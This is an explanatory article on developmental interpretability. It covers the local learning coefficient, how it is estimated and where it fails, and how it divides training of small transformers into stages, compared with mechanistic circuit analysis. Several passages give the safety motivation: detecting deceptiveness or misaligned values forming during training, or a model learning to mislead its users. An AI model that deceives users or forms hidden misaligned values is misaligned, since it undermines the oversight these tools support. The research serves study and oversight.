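# Whether geometric signals from training can replace interpreting an AI model's concepts

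## What the question is and where it comes from

Developmental interpretability is a field of AI research that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its characteristic tools are geometric training signals, numbers computed from how a network's prediction error changes when its internal settings move slightly. These signals are label-free in the sense that researchers can compute them without first deciding which concept, skill or mechanism to look for. A plateau or sharp turn in a signal can show that something in the network has reorganised, and roughly when, but it does not by itself show what the reorganisation is about. Researchers disagree about how much of the work of interpreting a model these signals can replace.

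### Training and what forms during it

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of training: an architecture (the fixed plan of operations), a dataset, an objective that scores the network on the data, and a learning rule that repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that score, called the loss. A language model, for instance, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability.

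The loss depends on all of the network's parameters. If there were only two, you could draw the loss as a surface with hills and valleys. Researchers use the same picture for networks with billions of parameters. They call the loss as a function of all the parameters the loss landscape, and they describe training as moving downhill on it. Developers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can later use these to measure the network at many points in its development.

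Simon and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a model can record every parameter and every loss value, so the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than lack of access. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of repeated layers with two types of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. It has 154 public checkpoints.

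Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such components compute. Researchers usually study circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a particular computation. They test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they remove or replace a component's output and see how the predictions change. The best-known circuit is the induction circuit, in which attention heads continue a sequence by copying. If "A B C" has appeared earlier in a text and "A B" comes up again, the circuit uses the first occurrence to predict "C".

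The induction circuit also shows why researchers might watch training rather than only its result. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), recounts how Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed the circuit across training checkpoints in 2022. At first, the models gained nothing from the earlier occurrence of a phrase. Then, in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier context. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump, so someone watching the loss alone could easily have missed one of the larger changes in how these models work.

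### The founding programme

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues) set out the research programme in July 2023, after a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. The name comes from developmental biology, which tries to understand an organism through the steps by which it grew from an embryo. Mechanistic interpretability mostly looks for circuits in a finished network. The new programme would instead follow each abrupt change in a network's structure as it formed during training.

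The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. It deals with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same function or the same loss. Neural networks are such models, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives a simple reason. Many networks use units (ReLUs) that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit can be offset by halving the weights coming out, without changing what the network computes. The size of an individual weight therefore means little. The theory instead concerns the whole set of parameter settings that do about equally well, and the shape of that set. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how freely the parameters can vary near a solution without raising the loss.

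The theory also gave a reason to expect sudden changes. It describes an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. In classical statistical models this distribution narrows gradually around one answer, but in singular models it can jump to a quite different region of the landscape, giving up simplicity for accuracy. These jumps are the theory's phase transitions. Actual training instead moves a single parameter setting along a single path. Hoogland and colleagues conceded that the abrupt changes people see in training appear to be a different kind of transition, but conjectured that most of them are also phase transitions in the theory's sense, because the geometry of the landscape governs both. They had checked the details by hand in one toy model. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post favourably,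 still counted the link between ideal inference and real training among the theory's key missing pieces.

A separate argument explains why safety researchers should care. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Standard tests will not reliably tell such networks apart, but a measurement that responds to the internal difference might. In a comment on the founding post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to focus on the abrupt changes. Between these changes, he argued, a model's behaviour drifts slowly, so an outside observer can extrapolate and has plenty of warning. Developers most need to know about the abrupt changes because extrapolation fails there.

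The programme's stated aims were to detect structural changes during training, trace each to a subset of the weights, and place it among the other structures in the network. Hoogland and colleagues described the everyday use of this information as guiding evaluations and interpretability tools on "when and where to look". More ambitiously, they hoped developers might prevent dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming, or abort training when the corresponding transition appeared. Detecting a change is enough to point other tools at a checkpoint, but aborting a run because deceptiveness is forming requires someone to know that the change is deceptiveness. Interpretation was a separate step from the beginning. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023), the introduction to a series of posts on the programme, listed detecting, locating, interpreting and preventing the sudden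 onset of capabilities.

The founding post listed several ways the programme could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually. Transitions might be too frequent to sort through, or too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the finished model. Each transition might also involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. This last worry assumes that researchers would still be interpreting the model; the programme aimed to reduce how much interpretation they had to do.

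### Measures that start from the mechanism

Researchers could also see past the loss curve by first understanding the mechanism and then building a measure of it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. The model is given two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but nearly all the others wrong. Accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to near 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed jump is known as grokking.

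Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it adds by rotating. It turns each input number *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, for each of five frequencies *w*. It combines these using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives cos *w*(*a* + *b*) and sin *w*(*a* + *b*). For each candidate answer *c* it then computes cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one, but adding up the waves from all five makes the right answer stand out. Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing all the other frequencies from the network's outputs lowered it by 70%.

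Once they knew the five frequencies, they could examine earlier stages of training with two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at those frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation mechanism becomes usable. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those waves are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Together, the measures split the run into three periods. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation circuit formed, although training loss and test loss both stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, and test performance jumped only in this last stage of a gradual change.

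This is about as complete an account of a training run as the field has, but both measures depend on five frequencies that came from a long manual analysis of the finished model. Nanda and colleagues said that the measures suit small networks trained on one algorithmic task, and that larger models would need measures that do not depend on the task. They also had no general way to predict when a transition would happen.

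Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared parameters, which can be computed without knowing about frequencies or rotations. It fell smoothly while the circuit formed and steeply during the clean-up, and its bends lined up with the boundaries between periods. This sum is label-free, though it is not a landscape measurement. It gave much the same timetable, but nobody could have learned from it that the network was doing trigonometry.

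Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, propose the LLC as a label-free alternative. They tracked it through the training of two small transformers and used its plateaus to divide each run into stages. They write that both approaches can reveal developments that are not visible in the loss, but that theirs does not require understanding the mechanism beforehand. In principle, the LLC could also be estimated during training, since this needs only the current checkpoint and some data. But according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have so far detected such changes and matched them to known events only after training was over.

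### Discovery or postponement

One view is that these signals' lack of information about meaning is a strength. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that a network's concepts need not have any natural human description; researchers have mostly studied the ones that do. A search that begins from a list of human concepts will probably miss the others. Measuring the landscape doesn't require such a list, so it could detect a structure that no one would have thought to look for. Geometric measurements also have a practical advantage. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, observe that people assemble circuit accounts by hand, one task and one checkpoint at a time, whereas a computer can repeat geometric measurements over every component and every checkpoint.

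The boldest version of this view goes beyond detection. *SLT for AI safety*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, expects that understanding the geometry of the landscape will prove equivalent to understanding a model's internal structure and how it generalises. If that is right, interpretation in the usual sense would be one way to read information the geometry already contains. This is only a forecast, and the essay says that even success would not guarantee safety.

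The opposing view is that a label-free signal only postpones the question of what was found. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the people who build the signals. Hoogland and colleagues describe the LLC's advantage over mechanism-based measures, but add that once a change is detected, "it remains to interpret the change". Ji and colleagues similarly say that geometric measurements in general do not, on their own, identify which computation has changed. A developer who sees the signal change at a checkpoint knows that the checkpoint deserves attention, but not yet whether the model has learned to close brackets or to mislead its users.

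Put this way, the two views are largely compatible, because someone can find a structure without using a human concept and still not know what it is. They conflict over the strong claim that geometry and structure are equivalent, and over how much anyone can usefully do between finding a structure and knowing what it is. A weakness of the postponement view is that it assumes there is a definite answer to postpone. Barez and colleagues treat whether such an answer exists as an open problem. Calling an attention head a "previous-token copier" partly reflects a choice about the level of description, and several mechanistic accounts can fit the same behaviour and interventions.

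### Three things "interpreting" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as interpreting a change, which can mean at least three things. One is naming the concept that a structure represents. Another is describing the mechanism, or how the components produce their result step by step. A third is stating the consequences for behaviour, including what the model will now do that it would not have done before, and on which inputs.

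For the addition network, we know the name ("addition modulo 113"), the mechanism (rotation through five frequencies) and the consequence (correct answers on pairs it never saw in training). But knowing one does not always reveal the others. At epoch 1,400 the network already answered its training pairs correctly, and an observer who saw only those answers might have given it the same name, although it had memorised them and failed on new pairs. Anyone could have discovered that failure by testing some unseen pairs, without knowing the mechanism. Barez and colleagues also warn that identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically allow researchers to control the behaviour it produces.

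Someone deciding whether to continue a training run or release a model mostly needs to know what the model will do. A label-free signal could be very useful if it helped them judge that soundly, even if it never named a concept or identified a mechanism. Testing is the obvious way to connect such a signal to the model's behaviour. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so all of them can be tested. A language model's inputs have no such limit, and two models that agree on every test so far may be computing their answers differently.

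## How the degeneracy of the loss landscape is measured

Suppose training has reached a minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. Some of the surrounding parameter settings do almost as well. If we let the loss rise by a small tolerance ε, the settings that qualify fill some volume around the minimum, and this volume shrinks as ε does. The LLC measures how fast it shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the exponent λ in the law

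volume ≈ *c* · ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant. In some landscapes the right-hand side also contains a power of log(1/ε). A low λ means that plenty of room remains even at a strict tolerance, so the solution is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in terms of information: each time ε halves, specifying the parameters precisely enough takes about λ more bits.

### Worked values

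With a single parameter *w* and a loss of *w*², the loss is within ε of its minimum when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. A loss of *w*⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and the length of its interval is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the second shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2.

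The loss (*u* + *v*)² has two parameters, but raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change it. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a strip around the line *u* = −*v*, with a width proportional to √ε. The LLC is therefore 1/2, as if there were only one parameter. This is because the loss depends only on *u* + *v*, which we could treat as a single parameter. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables do not affect the LLC.

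| Loss near the minimum | Size of the region with loss below ε | LLC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *w*² | length 2√ε | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | length proportional to the fourth root of ε | 1/4 |
| *u*² + *v*² | area πε | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | area proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
| *u*²*v*² | area proportional to √ε · log(1/ε) | 1/2 |
| *u*²*v*⁴ | area proportional to the fourth root of ε | 1/4 |

When the directions do not interact, each quadratic one adds 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic one adds 1/4 and each unused one adds nothing. The LLC is then roughly half the number of parameters in effective use. Steepness does not affect it, so 100*w*² has the same LLC as *w*². Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin, although people often call it a measure of flatness.

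Three different losses in the table have an LLC of 1/2, and two have 1/4, so the LLC alone doesn't determine the shape of the landscape, let alone what the network computes. A low LLC also doesn't show that the task is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends an easy function (copying the input) with a hard one (a random lookup table). They choose the blend so that the easy function has an LLC of 1/2 and the hard one 1/16. The LLC measures how much precision a solution requires from one particular model, and a differently built model could rank the same two functions the other way. Lau and colleagues suspect that real neural networks are less arbitrary than this example, but leave the question open.

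### Accuracy against degeneracy

The LLC matters in singular learning theory because it helps determine which solution the theory's idealised Bayesian learner prefers. After *n* examples, the share of the learner's probability that falls in the region around a given minimum depends on the region's free energy, which is approximately

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss per example at the minimum and log is the natural logarithm. Regions with lower free energy receive more probability. The loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the LLC term only with its logarithm, so degeneracy counts for most when data are scarce.

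If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler one but an LLC 5 higher, it becomes the more probable of the two once 0.01*n* exceeds 5 log *n*, at about *n* = 4,170. The change is abrupt because a region's probability is proportional to *e* to the power −*F*. If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, the simpler solution is about four times as probable at 4,000 examples, but the complex one is nearly twenty times as probable at 4,500. This is the jump between regions that the founders of developmental interpretability hoped to find in real training.

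Lau and colleagues say that the LLC's influence on which solutions a model learns has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent. That extension is still a hypothesis, partly because a training step is not equivalent to an extra example in the formula. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found encouraging evidence in small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, which went through rapid transitions under both kinds of learning.

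In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) ran a more demanding test to see whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the time to grok varied with the free energy change in a consistent direction, but with a lot of scatter. In 60 toy networks of another kind, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so that experiment was inconclusive.

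The trade-off also cannot explain why the loss and the LLC fell together for part of training in both transformers that Hoogland and colleagues tracked. A solution that is both more accurate and more degenerate would have lower free energy at every *n*, so the formula does not explain why training would reach it late.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander near a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises:

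1. Start from a copy of the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Move them in many small steps. Each step combines a push downhill on the loss for a random batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint and a random jolt. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
3. Average the loss over the points visited, usually after discarding the first part of the walk, and subtract the loss at the checkpoint.
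4. Multiply the difference by a constant, *nβ*, which also sets how strong the downhill push is relative to the jolts.

The one-parameter examples show why this works. If we ignore the pull back to the checkpoint, a long walk on the loss *w*² has an average loss of 1/(2*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives 1/2. On *w*⁴ the average is 1/(4*nβ*), which gives 1/4. In a more degenerate landscape, the jolts more often lead to places where the loss is still low, so the loss rises less on average.

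The first setting the researcher has to choose is *β*, the inverse temperature. A lower *β* lets the walk climb further up the sides of the basin. Lau and colleagues derive *β* = 1/log *n* from the theory, where *n* is the size of the dataset. For a million examples, this makes *nβ* about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found that such large values require tiny steps, so they replaced *n* with the batch size, which gave *nβ* = 21.7 for their language model. At that setting, an LLC estimate of 21.7 corresponds to an average loss increase of 1, whereas the definition uses a tolerance that shrinks to zero.

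The strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, called localisation, also has to be chosen. If the pull is too weak, the walk escapes to a better solution and the estimate can turn negative, and if it is too strong, the walk explores very little. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that even the exact LLC requires a choice of neighbourhood size, because the most degenerate point in the neighbourhood determines its value. The estimate explodes if the steps are too large and does not converge if they are too small. Hoogland and colleagues tuned these settings by sweeping over a grid and inspecting the running estimates. They also had to recheck earlier checkpoints, because settings that worked at the end of training could fail there. Estimating the whole LLC curve for a model with about 3 million parameters took around 200 GPU-hours.

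### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is a property of a minimum, and most checkpoints aren't minima. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this. They report that their estimates were stable throughout training when the localisation was strong enough, but describe why the method works away from minima as an open problem.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows how badly the estimate can go wrong. On a plain slope, the walk heads downhill until the localisation stops it. Its average loss is then lower than the checkpoint's, so the estimate is negative, by an amount that depends on the slope and on how far the walk can go. Cai found this in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The standard estimate averaged −3,161 after the first epoch, crossed zero between epochs 8 and 9, and reached 373 by epoch 100. When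 Cai subtracted the lowest loss found on each walk instead of the checkpoint's loss, the same walks gave a curve that fell from 235 to 91. The same training runs could therefore be reported as showing growing or shrinking complexity, depending on which loss was subtracted.

One remedy is to use the variance of the losses along the walk. In theory, (*nβ*)² times this variance converges to the same LLC, and no reference loss is needed. But researchers usually measure each loss on a small batch, and differences between batches add to the variance. Cai evaluates every point on several batches, estimates this noise from how much the results differ, and subtracts it. In a toy problem where the correct value for the walk was about 0.55, the estimate was 6.8 without the correction and 0.58 with it.

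For the digit networks, the correction changed the apparent course of training. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected measure fell in all five networks, while the corrected one rose after a low point that the noise had hidden. Researchers use such turning points to divide training into stages. The early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localisation strength, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one setting. Still, Cai doesn't call the result an LLC. It depends on the chosen radius, and it did not hold up under an attempt to remove the effect of the slope.

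### Checks against known values

The true LLC is unknown for nearly all networks. The main exception is deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn, with no other operations in between. Their output depends only on the product of the matrices, and many combinations of matrices give the same product, so their loss landscapes are highly degenerate. With two layers of one parameter each and a target of zero, the loss is *u*²*v*², as in the table. Mathematicians have derived exact LLCs for much larger deep linear networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

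Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) ran a stricter test in *From Global to Local*. The earlier comparison used the lowest LLC available in each network, which is only a lower bound for a randomly generated solution. They built solutions with different amounts of degeneracy whose exact LLCs they knew, and compared five sampling methods on them. Every method was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's walks diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. Plain SGLD also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, though it was accurate at more typical ones.

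A researcher working on a language model doesn't have the true value to tune against, which makes undetected errors more worrying. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that, on one attention head of a small transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers without warning when the steps were too large, whereas an adaptive variant (RMSProp-SGLD) failed conspicuously. The standard proofs that such samplers converge assume that the slope of the loss grows in a controlled way, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Their benchmark is good evidence that the estimator can work, but only for one kind of degeneracy. Lakkapragada's simpler test, on two-layer linear networks of varying rank, gave a curve of the expected shape with coefficients 13 to 14% too small.

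Estimates become less reliable as researchers narrow them to smaller parts of a network. Shirodkar's *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) ran the sampler on a small transformer that had grokked an arithmetic task. The estimate converged for the whole model (116.7) and for one MLP block (147), but it was negative for a single unit that had stopped contributing to the output, and no choice of settings fixed it. The block's estimate was also higher than that of the model containing it, which is a good reason not to read much into absolute values. The settings did not carry over to a similar model with a different activation function. Shirodkar also tuned the settings separately for 18 related checkpoints, and 7 still gave no usable estimate. There is evidence that samplers stray too far from the checkpoint in Pythia-1B as well.

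Shirodkar instead picks one inactive direction and measures how sharply the network's outputs respond as the parameters move along it. This recovers the power law directly. A response that grows like *w*⁴ gives 1/4, and the dead unit's response, which grows like *w*⁶, gives 1/6. The method needs no random walk, but another method must first find the direction, and many networks have no cleanly inactive directions.

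Relative comparisons of LLC estimates are better supported. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier (ResNet18), varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Most runs reached a training loss of zero, so the loss could not distinguish them, but lower LLC estimates consistently went with higher test accuracy.

### Comparison with curvature

The traditional way to describe a minimum is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in every direction. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the Hessian determines the volume of the low-loss region. If any direction has zero curvature, the formula for this volume fails because it divides by the product of the curvatures, which is then zero. The Hessian also doesn't measure how flat such a direction is. At the origin it is zero for both *u*⁴ + *v*⁴ and *u*²*v*⁴, but the first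 has an LLC of 1/2 and the second 1/4.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two common Hessian statistics, the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures, on a transformer that learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. The Hessian statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries that the LLC showed. This is a real advantage for the LLC, but the comparison is a weak test because a few very steep directions dominate both statistics.

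A better rival comes from working out what the estimator does on an ordinary quadratic basin. If a direction has curvature *h* and the localisation has strength *γ*, that direction contributes

½ · *nβh* / (*nβh* + *γ*).

Steep and shallow directions each contribute 1/2 to the exact LLC. In the estimate, a steep direction contributes nearly 1/2 but a shallow one contributes almost nothing, so a direction that matters slightly can look like one that doesn't matter at all.

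This probably explains why Lakkapragada's LLC estimates for polynomials were lower than expected, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. A polynomial's coefficients are all distinguishable, so its LLC should be about half its degree. But for inputs below 0.5, the hundredth power is practically zero, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss. The highest-degree polynomials also had up to 1,000 coefficients and only 500 data points to determine them. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can coincide on a restricted range, but two polynomials that agree on an interval are the same polynomial.

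Shirodkar tested a curvature measure of the same form as this expression on networks trained with seven different optimisers. It needs only one forward and backward pass per block, and it ranked the networks much as the sampler did, with rank correlations of 0.82 for MLP blocks and 0.79 for attention. Seven optimisers is a small sample, but the result suggests that much of what the sampler measures in practice may be curvature, as this measure counts it, and that the finer degeneracy in the theory adds less than the definition implies. A developmental study that reports LLC curves should include this faster measure as a baseline.

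### Judgement without labels

None of the sampler's settings requires anyone to name a concept, so the LLC is label-free in the sense used here. The choice of data comes closest to an exception, because the LLC depends on the data that define the loss. Measuring it only on computer code, for example, requires someone to decide that code is a category worth separating. Using a random sample of the training text avoids this.

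Choosing the temperature, localisation, step size and reference loss requires a different kind of judgement, about the scale at which to look and when a walk has gone wrong. Some of the criteria are impersonal, such as whether repeated walks agree, but others depend more on the researcher. Hoogland and colleagues justify estimates away from minima partly by noting that earlier work got sensible results there, and what looks sensible depends on what the researcher expects to see. Someone who already knows when the induction circuit forms, and adjusts the settings until the curve bends at that point, has used a label in the measurement without recording it. To prevent this, researchers can fix the settings before comparing the curve with any known event, then repeat the measurement at other settings, as Cai did with the localisation. The rule that divides a curve into stages also has settings,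 including how much to smooth, but once someone has fixed them a computer can draw the boundaries unaided.

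## Dividing training into stages without labels

Hoogland and colleagues divided their two training runs into stages using the LLC curve alone, then looked for what each model had learned in each stage. Because they worked in this order, we can tell that the stage boundaries came from the curve and the account of what the models learned came from people.

### From a curve to boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. A stage is a period of change between two of these plateaus. They expected a real network to change more gradually than the theory's idealised learner, which changes in jumps, but still to pause briefly between changes.

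Peaks and troughs are easy to find because the slope passes through zero there. A pause partway up a climb is harder to find because the slope may become small without reaching zero, so researchers have to decide how small is small enough. The slope was measured against the logarithm of training time because the LLC changes less as training goes on. This choice cannot move a peak or trough of the fitted curve, because the slope against log *t* is *t* times the slope against *t*, so both are zero at the same points. But it can change which pauses qualify. The spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing also matter.

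A plateau can be recognised only after the curve has left it, so anyone marking stage boundaries during training would mark them late.

### Two training runs and ten stages

The first model (LM) predicts text. It has about 3 million parameters in two layers of attention heads, with no MLPs, and trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The second model (LR) does linear regression from examples. It has about 50,000 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps. Each input is a short sequence of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, plus some noise. The rule differs between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the pairs in each one.

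| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What later tests found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses word position; predicts common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction circuit is complete |
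| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts roughly zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both trends continue |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

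The signs in the LLC column show that two of the four boundaries in each model are a peak and a trough, and the other two are pauses between stages in which the LLC moves in the same direction. A stricter tolerance could therefore have divided each model's curve into three stages instead of five.

The last column depends on human interpretation, because every entry came from a test that someone designed with a particular skill or mechanism in mind. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often one token follows another in the training data and compared the model's predictions with those frequencies. The match was closest around step 900. To see whether the model used word position, they set its position information to zero. This made no difference before step 900 and raised the loss afterwards. For the induction circuit, they fed the model random sequences and measured how strongly each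 attention head attended to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. They also compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th to measure how much the model gains from a long context.

They knew to run the last of these tests because Olsson and colleagues had already described induction heads. They had chosen the architecture so that they could compare their results with that work. The language model's stages were easy to name partly because people already knew a good deal about what such a model contains. Someone who ran the same procedure on an unfamiliar model would get the first four columns of the table but might have to leave much of the fifth blank.

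These tests support the stage boundaries only where a development begins or ends at one, because the stages cover all of training and any development will fall inside some stage. The boundary at step 900 has good support, since the model's reliance on single-token statistics peaks there and its use of position begins there. The induction circuit fits the boundaries less well. The heads that later form it start working together near the beginning of LM2, before their attention patterns visibly change, and attention to the previous token keeps rising through both LM3 and LM4.

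Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the stages roughly coincide with changes in the models, which seems right. A stronger test would have compared their stage boundaries with random ones, to see how often a boundary falls near a measurable change by chance. The loss curve is another useful baseline. It clearly shows the regression model's first two boundaries, so the LLC wasn't needed to find those, but it doesn't clearly show the language model's boundaries.

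### The unexplained stages

LM5 takes up two thirds of the language model's training. The loss fell by 0.34 in this stage, nearly as much as in LM4, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token rose by about 40%. The model was clearly still learning, but none of the tests showed a significant change. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same kind of model, calls this stage "convergence", but that describes the flattening curves rather than anything the model learned.

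Although LM5 has no descriptive name, its measurements can be compared with those of LM4. The loss fell almost as much, while the LLC rose only about a fifth as much. The model may have been refining what it already had instead of building something new. Or it may have built new structure while simplifying elsewhere, since the LLC is a single total in which opposite changes can cancel. It is also unclear whether LM5 is a single stage. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points (seeds), LM5 split further in three of five runs, but they drew no conclusion because the estimates are noisy late in training.

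LR5 looks more like a period of little change. The loss hardly moved, and performance on unusual inputs stayed roughly constant after changing for much of the run. This negative result is useful, but it rules out only the changes that someone tested for.

LM3 has a name, but part of it remains unexplained. Two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the previous token, yet the LLC falls slightly, although we would expect a model that is adding a mechanism to become more complex. The drop is small, but LM3 appeared in all five runs, so the drop is probably not noise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may involve interaction between heads. Until about this point, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues suggest more specifically that heads in different layers may then begin to coordinate to predict more complex phrases, and that this may displace structure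 the model had built for simpler ones.

The estimate could also fall without the model becoming simpler. Cai showed that the standard estimate comes out too low when a checkpoint lies on a slope rather than at a minimum, so the fall could occur because the landscape slopes more steeply around the LM3 checkpoints. Deciding between these explanations would require repeating the measurement with a corrected estimator and then examining the heads.

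A one-layer version of the language model makes it even harder to infer what a model is learning from the shape of its LLC curve. At step 900, the predictions of both the one-layer and two-layer models came closest to single-token statistics, and both models began to use position. But the one-layer model's LLC peaked at around step 400 and then fell until step 900, whereas the two-layer model's LLC rose until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why. Because the same skill appeared after a rise in one model and after a fall in the other, the shape of the curve alone cannot identify the skill.

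The long decline in the LLC during LR3 and LR4 is better understood. Many of the weights that rescale the model's internal values shrank to zero, even though nothing in the training set-up explicitly pushed them there. Once such a weight is zero, the later weights that multiply the rescaled value have no effect, so they add nothing to the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the decline. Over the same period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but became less reliable on unusually large ones.

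The LLC can also fall while behaviour barely changes. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In place of the loss they used regret, which is how far the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. The agent at first moved up or left at random, then learned to head for the top-left region, where the cheese often was, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each switch, regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. But after the agent had learned to go straight to the cheese, the LLC gradually declined in every run, while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, rather than estimate it from a sample, because there are only 14,520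 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese. They conclude that the network was changing how it represented the policy rather than what the agent did.

A developer could not tell from a falling LLC alone whether the model was becoming fragile, as in the regression experiment, or just losing unneeded complexity, as in the gridworld.

### Repeating the run

Hoogland and colleagues found the first four language-model stages and all five regression stages in all five seeds, and the regression curves varied little between seeds. The early boundaries may still depend on other parts of the set-up. For example, the language model's vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, which makes each pair of tokens more common than with a larger vocabulary. Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau after LM1 more prominent.

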